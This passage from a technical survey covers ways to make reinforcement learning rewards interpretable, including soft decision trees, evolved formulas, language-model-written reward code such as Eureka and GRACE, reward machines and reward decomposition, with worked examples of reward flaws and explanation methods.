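where $\lambda$ sets its strength. With $\lambda = 1$, a node that splits its inputs evenly contributes 0.69, one that sends 90% left contributes 1.20, and one that sends 99% left contributes 2.31. An even split makes less sense further down, where a node may handle only a few kinds of input in unequal numbers, so Frosst and Hinton halve the penalty at each level. They also average $\alpha_i$ over more data for the deeper nodes, which receive less of each batch.

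For rewards, the even split is questionable at the root too. If the cup is within 20 cm of the laptop in only 5% of the recorded steps, the correct threshold contributes 1.52 to the penalty. A strong enough penalty would push the threshold outwards, towards the median distance.

Kalra and Brown retrained both Atari trees with the penalty, and performance was mixed. They also tried it on the fixed-value tree for the digits 0 to 3, hoping to make the leaves specialise, but it didn't help, and the images of the nodes became heavily pixelated. Calculating the penalty over longer trajectories made the images only slightly clearer.

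### Displaying what a node responds to

A simple node for a 28 by 28 image has 785 parameters, too many to interpret as a list of numbers. Kalra and Brown display the node as an activation heatmap. Starting from a blank image, they switch each pixel on and off in turn and colour it by the resulting change in the routing probability. If the reward has only two inputs, as in CartPole, the heatmap can show the routing probability for every combination of their values.

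In the interpolated tree for the digits 0 to 3, the heatmaps were easy to interpret. The root separated 1 and 2 from 0 and 3 mainly by the lower central pixels. One node below it distinguished 1 from 2 by the vertical stroke of the 1 and the curves of the 2, and the other distinguished 0 from 3 by the left curve of the 0 and the middle cusp of the 3. These heatmaps were at least as clear as those of a tree trained on the digits' actual labels, although comparisons give much less information than labels.

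This kind of heatmap fully describes a simple node, which adds up each pixel's contribution. In a convolutional node, a pixel's effect can depend on its neighbours, so testing pixels one at a time on a blank image can miss how the node responds to a full image.

For Atari, Kalra and Brown instead used synthetic traces, which they adapted from Bobu and colleagues' feature traces. They sorted recorded states by the probability that the node sends them left and showed the two ends of the list. The viewer has to work out how the ends differ. These traces revealed faulty rewards in both games. But if the ends differ in more than one way, the viewer can't tell from the trace which difference the node uses.

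Both displays were less useful for deeper trees. In the depth-4 tree for the digits 0 to 9, the root separated upright shapes from rounded ones, but 2, 3, 5 and 8 appeared on both sides because people write them differently. Nodes at the next level distinguished kinds of vertical edge or curve, and the nodes below specialised in particular digits. Kalra and Brown could describe these tendencies but found it hard to say exactly how the tree routed an image, even though its soft reward performed almost as well as the neural network.

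In *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, Yang (2026) tries to make each node simpler. Yang measures how many inputs a node effectively uses by squaring each input's share of the total absolute weight, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. Two equal shares give 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give 1.2. In soft trees that classified digits of 8 by 8 pixels, the average node effectively used 45 of the 64 pixels. An L1 penalty reduced this to 30, and a new penalty that favours concentrated weights reduced it to 9, while accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. On a dataset of wines with 13 named measurements, the new penalty reduced the average number of inputs effectively used from 8.9 to 1.5, but accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%.

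Yang tested classifiers and policies, not rewards, and did not ask people to read the trees. The wine result is more relevant to readability, because a node that depends on one or two named measurements is close to an ordinary question. Using only nine pixels makes a node shorter to write down, but a single pixel has no meaning of its own, and the node would miss the same digit written slightly to one side.

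## Expressing the reward as a formula or a program

Formulas and programs need named measurements again, as weighted sums do, but one line can state a relation that a tree would approximate in many steps. Suppose the person in the cup example minds closeness to the laptop more when the cup is full. If $d$ is the distance in centimetres and $f$ is how full the cup is, from 0 to 1, the reward could be

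$$r = -f\,e^{-d/10}$$

Suppose the penalty per step for a cup is fullness × exp(−distance / 10), with distance in cm. The penalty for a full cup is then 0.37 at 10 cm and 0.05 at 30 cm, and for a half-full cup it is 0.18 at 10 cm. The designer supplies the variables and the allowed operations, and an algorithm searches for the expression. Gradient descent can adjust the 10, but it can't turn the multiplication into an addition because the choice of operation is discrete, so the algorithm has to propose whole expressions and score them.

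### Evolving a formula

Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, searched for rewards among small trees whose nodes are operations instead of yes-or-no questions. They allowed 17 operators:

- arithmetic, squares, and division by 10 or 100
- sine, cosine and tangent
- maximum, minimum and comparisons
- a gate that passes on one of two values, depending on the sign of a third

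They limited the trees to three layers. For a game with eight measurements, the seven two-input operators alone allow about 15 trillion such trees.

Their method, LISR, is for tasks where the agent learns its score only at the end of a run. The formula gives it something to learn from at every step, and the true score determines which formulas survive:

1. Create a population of random trees and pair each with a neural policy. Create a second group of policies that have no formula and evolve by combining parts of good policies and by random mutation.
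2. Let every policy act in the environment, and store all their experience together.
3. Train each paired policy on samples from this store, using its own tree as the reward.
4. Rank the policies by the true total score of a run.
5. Keep the best trees and make new ones, either by swapping branches between two trees or by replacing a branch with a random one. Return to step 2.

With 50 policies split evenly between the groups, LISR clearly beat a standard evolutionary algorithm that used no formulas on three of four simulated robots, and learned slightly more slowly on the fourth. Policies trained only on the formulas did poorly on the robots but reached the top score in two simple games, PixelCopter and Catcher. Sheikh and colleagues say the search needs much more experience than standard methods.

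They published one formula from PixelCopter, a helicopter game. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $h$ the helicopter's position, $k$ and $c$ its distances to the floor and ceiling, $b$ the distance to the next block, and $t$ and $u$ the positions of the block's top and bottom. The formula is then

$$r = \min(a/10,\; z), \qquad z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 = x_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

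$$x_1 = -\big|a - \min(\tan(\cos b),\, \cos c)\big|, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} q/10 & \text{if } h < 0 \\ a^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$q = \max\big(1,\; a,\; k,\; -|1-b|,\; hu,\; t(u-1)\big)$$

Sheikh and colleagues count 22 operations, compared with 5,634 parameters in the neural reward they tested against. They don't claim that the formula is interpretable, but they think it relies on trigonometric functions of the positions. It doesn't. Because $q$ is at least 1 and $a^2$ is never negative, $x_2$ is never below 0, while $x_1$ is never above 0. The two can be equal only when both are 0, which requires $a = 0$. For any other action $z$ is 0, and for $a = 0$ the minimum is 0 whatever $z$ is. The whole expression therefore reduces to

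$$r = \min(0,\; a/10)$$

None of the positions affects the reward. Software usually numbers a game's actions from 0, which makes the reward 0 at every step. A policy trained on this reward could still rank first, because policies are ranked by the game's own score. A reader can work out on paper that the reward is 0, which is impossible with 5,634 parameters, but only after simplifying the formula.

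### Generating formulas with a neural network

Another way to search is to train a neural network to write formulas one symbol at a time. It might write "multiply", then "−0.5", then "close to laptop". The algorithm scores the finished formula and makes the choices behind good formulas more likely. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) changes the usual training objective, which is the average score of everything the network writes. Only the best formula matters in the end, so the method maximises

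$$J(\theta;\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau) \mid R(\tau) \ge R_\varepsilon(\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\tau$ is a formula, $R(\tau)$ is its score, and $R_\varepsilon(\theta)$ is the score that only the best fraction $\varepsilon$ of its formulas reach. Suppose one network always writes formulas that score 0.6, and another writes 95 that score 0.2 for every 5 that score 0.9. The first has the better average (0.6 against 0.235), but with $\varepsilon$ at 5% the second wins by 0.9 to 0.6.

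If the data are an expert's runs, the score can measure how well a formula separates them from other runs. *S-REINFORCE* (2023), which searches for policy formulas, notes that the network used in the search tends to settle early on one kind of expression and stop exploring. The method therefore goes back to evolving a population of formulas.

### Paying by stage

A formula that uses only the present state can't reward a sequence of events. If the arm must deliver the cup and then return to the shelf, the empty gripper passes over the same spot before and after the delivery, and the formula gives the same reward both times. A reward machine adds memory through a small automaton, which is a list of stages with rules for moving between them and a set reward for each move. For the cup, the stages could be "not holding", "holding" and "delivered".

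The reward amounts need to be chosen carefully. Suppose lifting the cup gives a reward of 3, delivering it gives 10 and ends the run, and putting it back on the shelf returns the machine to "not holding". An agent that delivers the cup gets 13 in total, but one that keeps lifting it and putting it back can get 15 in ten steps by lifting it five times.

In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou, 2022), the designer writes the structure of a reward machine and leaves the reward amounts blank. The method then infers the amounts that best separate expert runs from others. The resulting machines made training on complex tasks more efficient and generalized to environments with different configurations. However, designing the stages by hand is still laborious, and large machines are hard to understand.

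### Eureka: code refined by training results

Language models can write both the structure and the numbers. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a short description of a task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines its variables, then asked for a reward function in Python. One search has five rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each function that runs without errors.
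3. A fitness function, which the designer wrote beforehand, scores each policy on the task itself.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, its score, and the value of each of its terms at intervals during training. It writes 16 modified versions for the next round.

Five independent searches per task produce up to 400 candidate rewards. Ma and colleagues call the feedback in step 4 reward reflection. The final score alone doesn't show which term helped, but if a term's value never changes during training, the policy probably isn't learning to affect it. When the researchers sent back only the scores, average performance on nine standard robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

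Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by experts on all nine of these tasks and on 15 of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's claim to outperform experts on 83% of the tasks seems to include ties. Ma and colleagues also let GPT-4 start from the experts' rewards, and the results were better than both the experts' rewards and those Eureka wrote from scratch, even where the expert's reward was poor. They suggest that people are good at choosing relevant variables and worse at turning them into a reward.

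Eureka needs the fitness function from the start. For "rotate the object to this position", the function can be a simple test of success. For carrying coffee, it would have to weigh spills against closeness to the laptop, and deciding how to weigh them is most of the problem the reward was meant to solve. When Ma and colleagues replaced the fitness feedback with a person's written comments on a running humanoid robot, most of 20 people shown both results preferred the one produced with the comments, although it ran a little slower.

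One of the rewards shows how misleading a clear name can be. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand, and after GPT-4's edits the reward is

$$r = 0.5\,e^{-30\delta} + 0.3\,e^{-10d} - 0.2\,p(\omega)$$

where $\delta$ measures the remaining rotation, $d$ is the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object, and $p$ is a term named "angular velocity penalty". The penalty is 0 up to a speed $\omega$ of 0.5, and above that it is $e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$.

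| Speed | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.51 | −0.190 |
| 0.6 | −0.121 |
| 1 | −0.016 |
| 2 | −0.0001 |

The penalty jumps to almost 0.2 just above the threshold and then shrinks as the object spins faster, although its name suggests that it would grow. An object that has passed the threshold therefore loses less reward by spinning quickly.

Training a policy for every candidate reward takes a lot of compute. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two later systems that make training less demanding. CARD refines reward code using feedback on trajectories, without training a policy at each round, and PROF works in offline settings, where the agent learns from saved data.

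### GRACE: code from demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, replace Eureka's fitness function with demonstrations. Their method starts from expert runs and runs of a random policy. In the experiments, the language model received neither the environment's source code nor a description of it. The method has five steps:

1. The language model reads a random selection of expert runs and writes a first set of reward functions, which should give expert states high rewards and other states low ones. It can first mark which expert states complete the task, so that the rest count as negative examples.
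2. A fitness formula scores each function on the expert and negative states.
3. The algorithm picks functions to modify, favouring those with high fitness. For each one, the language model receives the code, some of the states that it scores badly, and the rewards that it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
4. The algorithm keeps the fittest functions, up to a population of 20, and repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations.
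5. It trains a policy on the best function for a limited time, adds the policy's runs to the negative examples, and returns to step 2.

The fitness comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a classifier (the discriminator) tries to tell expert states from others. GRACE builds the discriminator from the reward function $r$:

$$D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

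$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D_r(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\big[\log(1 - D_r(s))\big]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action. A function gets high fitness when $D_r$ is near 1 on expert states and near 0 on negative ones. The chance of picking a function in step 3 is proportional to $e^{f(r)}$. Suppose the cup example has one expert state, with the cup delivered, and one negative state, with the cup tipped over, and that $\pi(a \mid s)$ is 0.5 in both.

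| Reward function | Cup delivered | Cup tipped | Fitness | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | −2 | −0.31 | 76% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | 23% |
| Reversed | −2 | 2 | −4.31 | 1% |

The constant function keeps a fair chance of being selected, so the search doesn't depend on a single lineage. The fitness never exceeds 0, but Sapora and colleagues publish curves that reach 1.0, so those curves must show a different measure. They define 1.0 as giving every expert state a higher value than the negative states.

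Step 5 finds mistakes in the reward that the first data can't reveal. A random policy rarely exploits them, but a policy trained on the reward may, and its runs become negative examples in the next search. However, this treats everything the new policy does as wrong. Once the policy behaves like the expert, the same states appear as both positive and negative examples, and no reward function can separate them. Sapora and colleagues repeated the cycle ten times for four simulated robots, revising the reward only when its fitness on the new runs was low. For grid mazes and an Android clock app, they didn't add any policy runs to the data.

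For each robot task, GRACE called the language model about 2,000 times (20 modifications in each of 100 generations), with either GPT-4o or the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B. Eureka writes a fifth as many candidates but trains a policy for every one that runs, while GRACE trains at most about ten policies during its search. On most tasks, agents trained on the finished code performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

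In a maze example of these modifications, the agent is instructed to go to a particular object. An early version of the code gave the full 100 points whenever the agent was within one cell of the target, and also when no target was visible, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. The later version gave 100 only if the target was in the cell directly in front of the agent, and 0 if no target was visible.

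The search can also settle on a rule that fits the examples but not the intended task. When the task was to open two doors in a set order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. Its only positive examples were the final states of expert runs, and both doors are open in those states whichever was opened first. Adding a run with the doors opened in the wrong order as a negative example corrects this. A reward machine would encode the order in its stages.

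### When code stops being readable

Whether a person can run a program in their head depends on its length, but GRACE's fitness formula does not limit length, so a longer function that separates the states slightly better always scores higher. Bewley and colleagues, by contrast, penalize each extra leaf in their trees, and LISR caps its trees at three layers.

The reward for setting a timer on an Android phone runs to about 220 lines. Its central rule is short:

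- The agent gets 0.2 for opening the timer tab.
- It gets up to 0.7 for the share of leading digits that it has typed correctly.
- It gets 100 when all the digits match.

If the instruction is to set a timer for six hours, the target is the digit string 60000, and an agent that has typed only the 6 gets 0.2 + 0.7/5 = 0.34. Most of the other lines extract numbers from the instruction and the screen, and a mistake in them matters as much as a mistake in the rule. The code that reads the instruction recognises only numerals and defaults to 60 seconds when it finds none. If the instruction spelled out "five minutes", the program would reward the agent for setting one minute.

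Helper functions shorten each reward but spread its logic across the code. In the maze experiments, GRACE built a shared library for 20 tasks, and after about ten generations it wrote few new helpers and mostly reused old ones. Reuse makes a reward easier to extend, but anyone checking one task's reward has to read every helper it uses, and editing a shared helper also changes the rewards of the other tasks that use it.

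Constants are harder to judge when the variables have no names. The reward for Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, has about a dozen terms on numbered features, with weights such as 2, 3 and 0.5. In the usual ordering of Hopper's measurements, feature 5 is forward speed, which would make the largest weight a reward for moving forward, but the code doesn't name it. The comments can also be wrong. In one, GPT-4o or Qwen described a line as a strong bonus for negative values of feature 0, on the grounds that expert states are typically negative. The line adds twice the negative value, which reduces the reward. With a later term included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the code slightly favours positive values, which it was meant to discourage.

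Terms added only for shaping raise a different problem, because a reader has to work out whether they change the goal. When a correct reward is too sparse to learn from, Sapora and colleagues have the language model rewrite it so that it rises steadily along expert runs. The maze code above gives $1/(1+d)$ per step, where $d$ is the distance to the target in cells, until the agent faces the target. An agent beside the target but facing away gets 0.5 per step. If it turns to face the target at once, it gets 100 and the run ends. If it waits for 99 of its 100 steps and then turns, it gets a total of 149.5, or about 138 with the discount factor of 0.999 used in training. The best policy under this code is therefore to wait until the last step to turn. An agent may never discover this, and GRACE's agents succeeded every time in a simple task of this kind.

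There is a known way to avoid the problem. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged if each step pays

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for some function $\Phi$ of the state, where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\Phi = 1/(1+d)$, an agent that moves from three cells away to two gains about 0.08, and one that waits beside the target loses 0.0005 per step. A shaping term in this form needs no further checking, provided that it is correctly coded and that $\Phi$ is 0 once the run has ended.

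### Checking generated code

Most automatic checks of generated code only confirm that it runs. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, makes this criticism of Code-as-Monitor, a system in which a model writes constraints for a robot to obey while it works. The survey credits Eureka with a stronger check because Eureka ranks every candidate by task performance. That check covers only the behaviour of the policies Eureka trained. The angular velocity penalty could remain in a high-scoring reward if those policies never spun the object fast enough for it to matter.

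*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) uses formal proofs to check controllers written by a language model. The method translates the code into logical constraints, and a solver called Z3 tries to prove that 11 requirements, such as never overshooting a limit, hold for all valid inputs. The best controller passed 62 of 65 checks, with three warnings and no errors. The proofs cover only the arithmetic and control flow that the translator supports. Another check, which looks for forbidden names in the code, didn't recognise helper functions that the language model had defined.

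The same technique would suit rewards, which are usually shorter than controllers. A designer could require that, with everything else equal, the reward never rises when the object spins faster. Eureka's formula breaks this rule, because raising the speed from 0.6 to 1 raises the reward by about 0.1. But the designer has to think of the requirement first, and a name like "angular velocity penalty" gives them little reason to check.

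## Splitting the reward into labelled parts

Eureka's term-by-term feedback shows which parts of a reward the policy learned to affect, but it doesn't explain a particular decision. If the robot arm slows down beside the laptop, an engineer may want to know whether it slowed down to keep the cup level or to stay clear of the laptop. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate prediction of future reward for each term.

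### From a sum of rewards to a sum of values

Many agents choose actions by estimating their value. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. When the reward is a sum of components $R_c$, the expectation of the sum equals the sum of the expectations:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

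Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $Q^\pi_c$ is the value of component $c$ alone under policy $\pi$. A component can contain thresholds, curves or a neural network, as long as the components are added together. A weighted sum of features is the special case in which each component is one feature times its weight.

The equation holds only if every component value refers to the same policy $\pi$, and it is easy to break this condition in training.

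### Which next action to assume

Q-learning, a standard way to estimate values, corrects its estimate after every step. The version for components is

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r_c$ is the reward just received under component $c$, and $s'$ is the next state. The designer has to decide which next action $a'$ to put in.

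Suppose the arm holds one cup of coffee that Ann and Ben both want. Serving Ann earns 1 under the component "Ann", serving Ben earns 0.8 under the component "Ben", and either one ends the run. Waiting earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. The right choice is to serve Ann at once. The estimated value of waiting depends on $a'$:

| Next action assumed | Waiting, "Ann" | Waiting, "Ben" | Total | What the arm does |
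|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each component's own best action | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.62 | Waits |
| The best action for the total | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | Serves Ann |
| The action actually taken, 10% of them random | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.89 | Serves Ann |
| A completely random action | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.77 | Serves Ann |

In the first row, one component is calculated as if the arm will serve Ann next and the other as if it will serve Ben. The arm can't do both, but waiting still appears to be worth 1.62, so it waits for ever and earns nothing. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) explains the general error with a similar three-action example. Adding each component's maximum value never gives less than the maximum of their summed values, and it gives more whenever no single action is best for every component. In another of the paper's examples, an agent surrounded by three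 pieces of fruit and a wall walks into the wall for ever if the discount factor is above 0.5. The paper proves that a low enough discount factor prevents this if the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. With four possible moves, a factor of 1/3 is low enough, but a reward three steps away then counts for only 4% of its size.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies agents built from several learners, each with its own reward, and an arbitrator that picks the action with the highest total value across learners. It shows that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy if each learner uses Sarsa, which updates with the action the agent takes next. If each learner uses ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that its own best action will be taken next, the agent's behaviour is globally suboptimal.

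Sarsa values are still awkward for explanations, because they describe the agent as it explores during training. The 0.02 in the third row comes from the chance that a random action serves Ben, which the finished agent would never do. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* that reducing exploration doesn't solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

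Their own method, drQ, uses the second row's rule, adapted from an earlier algorithm for teams of agents. Adding up its updates over all the components gives the ordinary Q-learning update for the total reward. They proved that each component also converges to its correct value under the optimal policy if the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces its learning rate suitably. The theorem doesn't cover the neural version used in their experiments.

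They compared the first three rules on Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could calculate the exact values. The second and third rules found the optimal policy and learned component values with almost no error. Under the first rule, an agent directly below the treasure kept moving right into a wall. Moving up to the treasure ends the run, while any other move leaves the gold available. The gold component therefore predicted extra reward for every move except the correct one, although the agent never went to collect the gold.

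### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

The first rule is the basic form of a method that *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) presented as a way to speed up learning. The method uses one neural network with a separate output, or head, for each component. If each component depends on only a few of the measurements, its values are much easier to learn than the values for the whole task. In a grid where the agent had to collect five pieces of fruit from ten possible places, a network with one head per place clearly outperformed the same network trained on the undivided reward.

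The best-known result is on Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Each pellet, fruit and ghost had its own reward component, with an added penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost.

| Player | Score, fixed start | Score, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
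| A3C, a standard algorithm, given the objects' positions | 2,423 | 589 |

A3C did about as well from raw pixels, so knowing where the objects were doesn't account for the gap. But the winning agent had many other advantages. It learned close to 1,800 small value functions, each for reaching one place on one of the four maps, and multiplied them by the points for whatever object was there. It also had two extra heads that encouraged exploration. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a head that memorised and replayed the moves that had completed each level. Replaying moves worked because the game is deterministic, and this version reached the maximum score of 999,990.

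The Ms. Pac-Man agent's value functions assumed completely random future moves, as in the table's last row, instead of using the first rule. The components don't contradict each other, since they all assume the same policy, but the agent doesn't follow that policy. Laroche and colleagues found that this rule makes an agent too cautious near danger, because a random walk beside a ghost often ends in a collision. Van Seijen and colleagues had the same problem when only a few pellets were left, as the ghost values outweighed the pellet values and the agent struggled to finish levels. They fixed this by rescaling the combined value of the scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. Play improved, but after the rescaling the heads no longer add up to an expected score, so a reader can't use them to see how many points the agent is giving up to avoid a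 ghost.

### Explaining a choice between two actions

When the component values do belong to the agent's own policy, Juozapaitis and colleagues use them to explain why the agent prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$. Their reward difference explanation (RDX) is the list of differences

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose the arm can take a slow detour around the laptop ($a_1$) or carry the cup quickly past it ($a_2$), and the reward has five components:

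| Component | Difference in favour of the detour |
|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | +4 |
| Keeping the cup from tilting | +3 |
| Keeping to a marked path | +1 |
| Speed | −5 |
| Smoothness | −1 |

The total is +2, so the arm takes the detour. Five differences are easy to read, but some rewards have many more components. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the reward for a program that played the video game Dota 2, which had over ten. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which lists only the decisive differences. It starts from the total disadvantage of the chosen action:

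$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c| = 5 + 1 = 6$$

The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs $d$:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

To find it, a program adds advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds $d$. The laptop's 4 is too small, but the laptop and tilt together make 7, which is enough, so the marked path doesn't appear.

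The negative part shows why the agent needed every advantage in that set. First take the sum of the set without its smallest member:

$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c - \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c = 7 - 3 = 4$$

Then find the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs $v$:

$$\text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

The loss of speed, at 5, is enough by itself. The full explanation is that the arm takes the detour because it benefits the laptop and the tilt, and that without the benefit to the tilt, the loss of speed would have outweighed the benefit to the laptop. If several sets are equally small, the method selects the one with the largest sum. When every difference is positive, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, although the strict inequality in the formula would still require one advantage.

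*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists several later works that combine these explanations with other methods, and Saulières counts ten works that explain behaviour through expected rewards, often by decomposition. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each component's value by future time step. This would show whether an arm gains its 4 points from the laptop in the next two steps or much later.

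Juozapaitis and colleagues tried their explanations on Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing task from the section on decision trees. Close to the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the decisive differences came from the shaping rewards for low velocity and for being near the pad. The crash penalty hardly mattered there or at most other decisions. They also noticed that an agent trained with the first rule predicted large positive values for components that can only give penalties. They traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, which can produce small positive estimates early in training that later updates amplify. If the agent had predicted only a single total, positive components would have hidden the error. These were the researchers' own case studies, and a larger study with non-expert users was still under way when they published.

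### Component values as a design tool

Q-learning suits agents with a short list of possible actions. Robots usually have continuous actions, such as how hard to drive each joint, and often use actor-critic methods. One network, the critic, estimates the value of actions, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic values highly. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a recipe for adding components to such a method:

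1. Give the critic one output per component.
2. Train each output with the method's usual rule, using only that component's reward.
3. Add the outputs together, with their weights, before updating the actor.

They applied it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, and tested it on eight simulated control tasks with SAC's published settings. Applying the recipe directly did significantly worse than SAC, for two reasons. First, SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter its tendency to overestimate. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component makes the total too low, the reverse of the mistake in the coffee example. MacGlashan and colleagues instead take all the components from whichever critic has the lower total. Second, training on one component could undo progress on another, which they reduced with an existing method for balancing conflicting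 updates. With both changes, the average score was slightly above SAC's, although scores varied more between runs. The decomposed agent was clearly better on a hard course for a two-legged walker.

For continuous actions they also introduce a measure called influence. It compares the direction in which the critic pushes the action with and without component $i$:

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a)\big\| = \lambda\,\big\|w_i \nabla_a Q_i(s,a)\big\|$$

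$Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, $w_i$ is the component's weight and $\lambda$ is a step size. The second form follows because the two totals differ only by $w_i Q_i$, and it shows that influence measures how steeply a component's value changes with the action. A crash penalty of −50 that applies whatever the agent does has a large value but no influence. The measure can't rank the components if a reward has only two and the agent has found the exact best action within its range, because the two slopes are then equal and opposite and each component has half the influence.

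MacGlashan and colleagues describe three faults that they found by looking at components:

- In Lunar Lander, the critic's prediction for the landing bonus went flat at the end of each run, while the true value kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it pays the bonus, and the agent's measurements don't change during the wait. Adding a measurement of the time since the craft stopped moving made the predictions much better.
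- The predicted value of the crash penalty was sometimes positive, which is the sign error that Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen. Forcing it to stay negative did not improve the landings but made the values easier to read.
- On the walker's obstacle course, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward early in training, so the agent tended to stand still. The researchers raised the penalty's weight gradually from 0.01 to 1, and the walker made significantly more progress early in training.

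The plain agent eventually learned good policies on both tasks, so these examples show how to diagnose a fault more than they prove a gain in performance. The influence measure also confirmed, in a different type of agent, that shaping rewards continue to dominate in Lunar Lander. Because the weights are separate from the component values, an engineer can immediately recalculate the current policy's value under any new weights. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that this recalculation doesn't predict how the agent would behave after retraining on those weights.

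### Networks, cars and robots

In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) apply decomposition to a simulated 5G network that streams virtual reality and games to three users. Each user has an agent that sets the data rate. The reward has components for delay, the share of packets delivered and the data rate. The packet component is 1 if at least 99% of packets arrive, 0.5 if at least 95% do, and 0 otherwise. Splitting the values showed that this component contributed most to good performance. The best version, which also used the components to choose actions, improved on the existing Adjust Packet Size algorithm by up to 10.7% on a quality index, 33.3% on delay and 67.9% on packet loss. That baseline differs in more than its reward, so the figures don't isolate the effect of decomposition.

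Driving rewards aren't always sums. The reward in *DriveZero* (2026) adds collision penalties and a bonus for reaching the goal, but it multiplies six scores between 0 and 1, such as comfort and distance from the kerb. If two of the scores are 0.5 and the rest are 1, the product is 0.25. Raising either score to 1 adds 0.25, while raising both adds 0.75, so there is no natural way to divide the 0.75 loss between them. *DriveZero* divides it by a fixed rule and trains an eight-part critic on the result, for diagnosis and to give the critic more detailed targets. The policy still trains on the undivided reward. To interpret the eight values, a reader needs to know the sharing rule as well as the labels. *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids the problem by starting with a separate reward and critic for each objective.

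Designers of recent walking robots mostly split the critic to make training easier. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for walking, moving the arm and timing the footsteps. *APEX* (2025) separates completing the task from imitating recorded movement, and *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) uses three groups with adjustable weights. The first two rescale each group's results to a common size before combining them, so the designer doesn't have to balance the groups by hand. But multiplying every imitation reward by ten then leaves the policy update unchanged, so the weights written in the reward no longer show how the robot trades one group against another.

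The evidence that separate critics help is weak. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained one simulated humanoid with two critics and another with one. The first succeeded in 65.2% of its reaches and the second in 53.8%. Yardımcı doesn't attribute the gap to the critics, because the comparison used only one run of each setup and the runs also differed in their update rule, training schedule and reward weights.

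### Parts that nobody labelled
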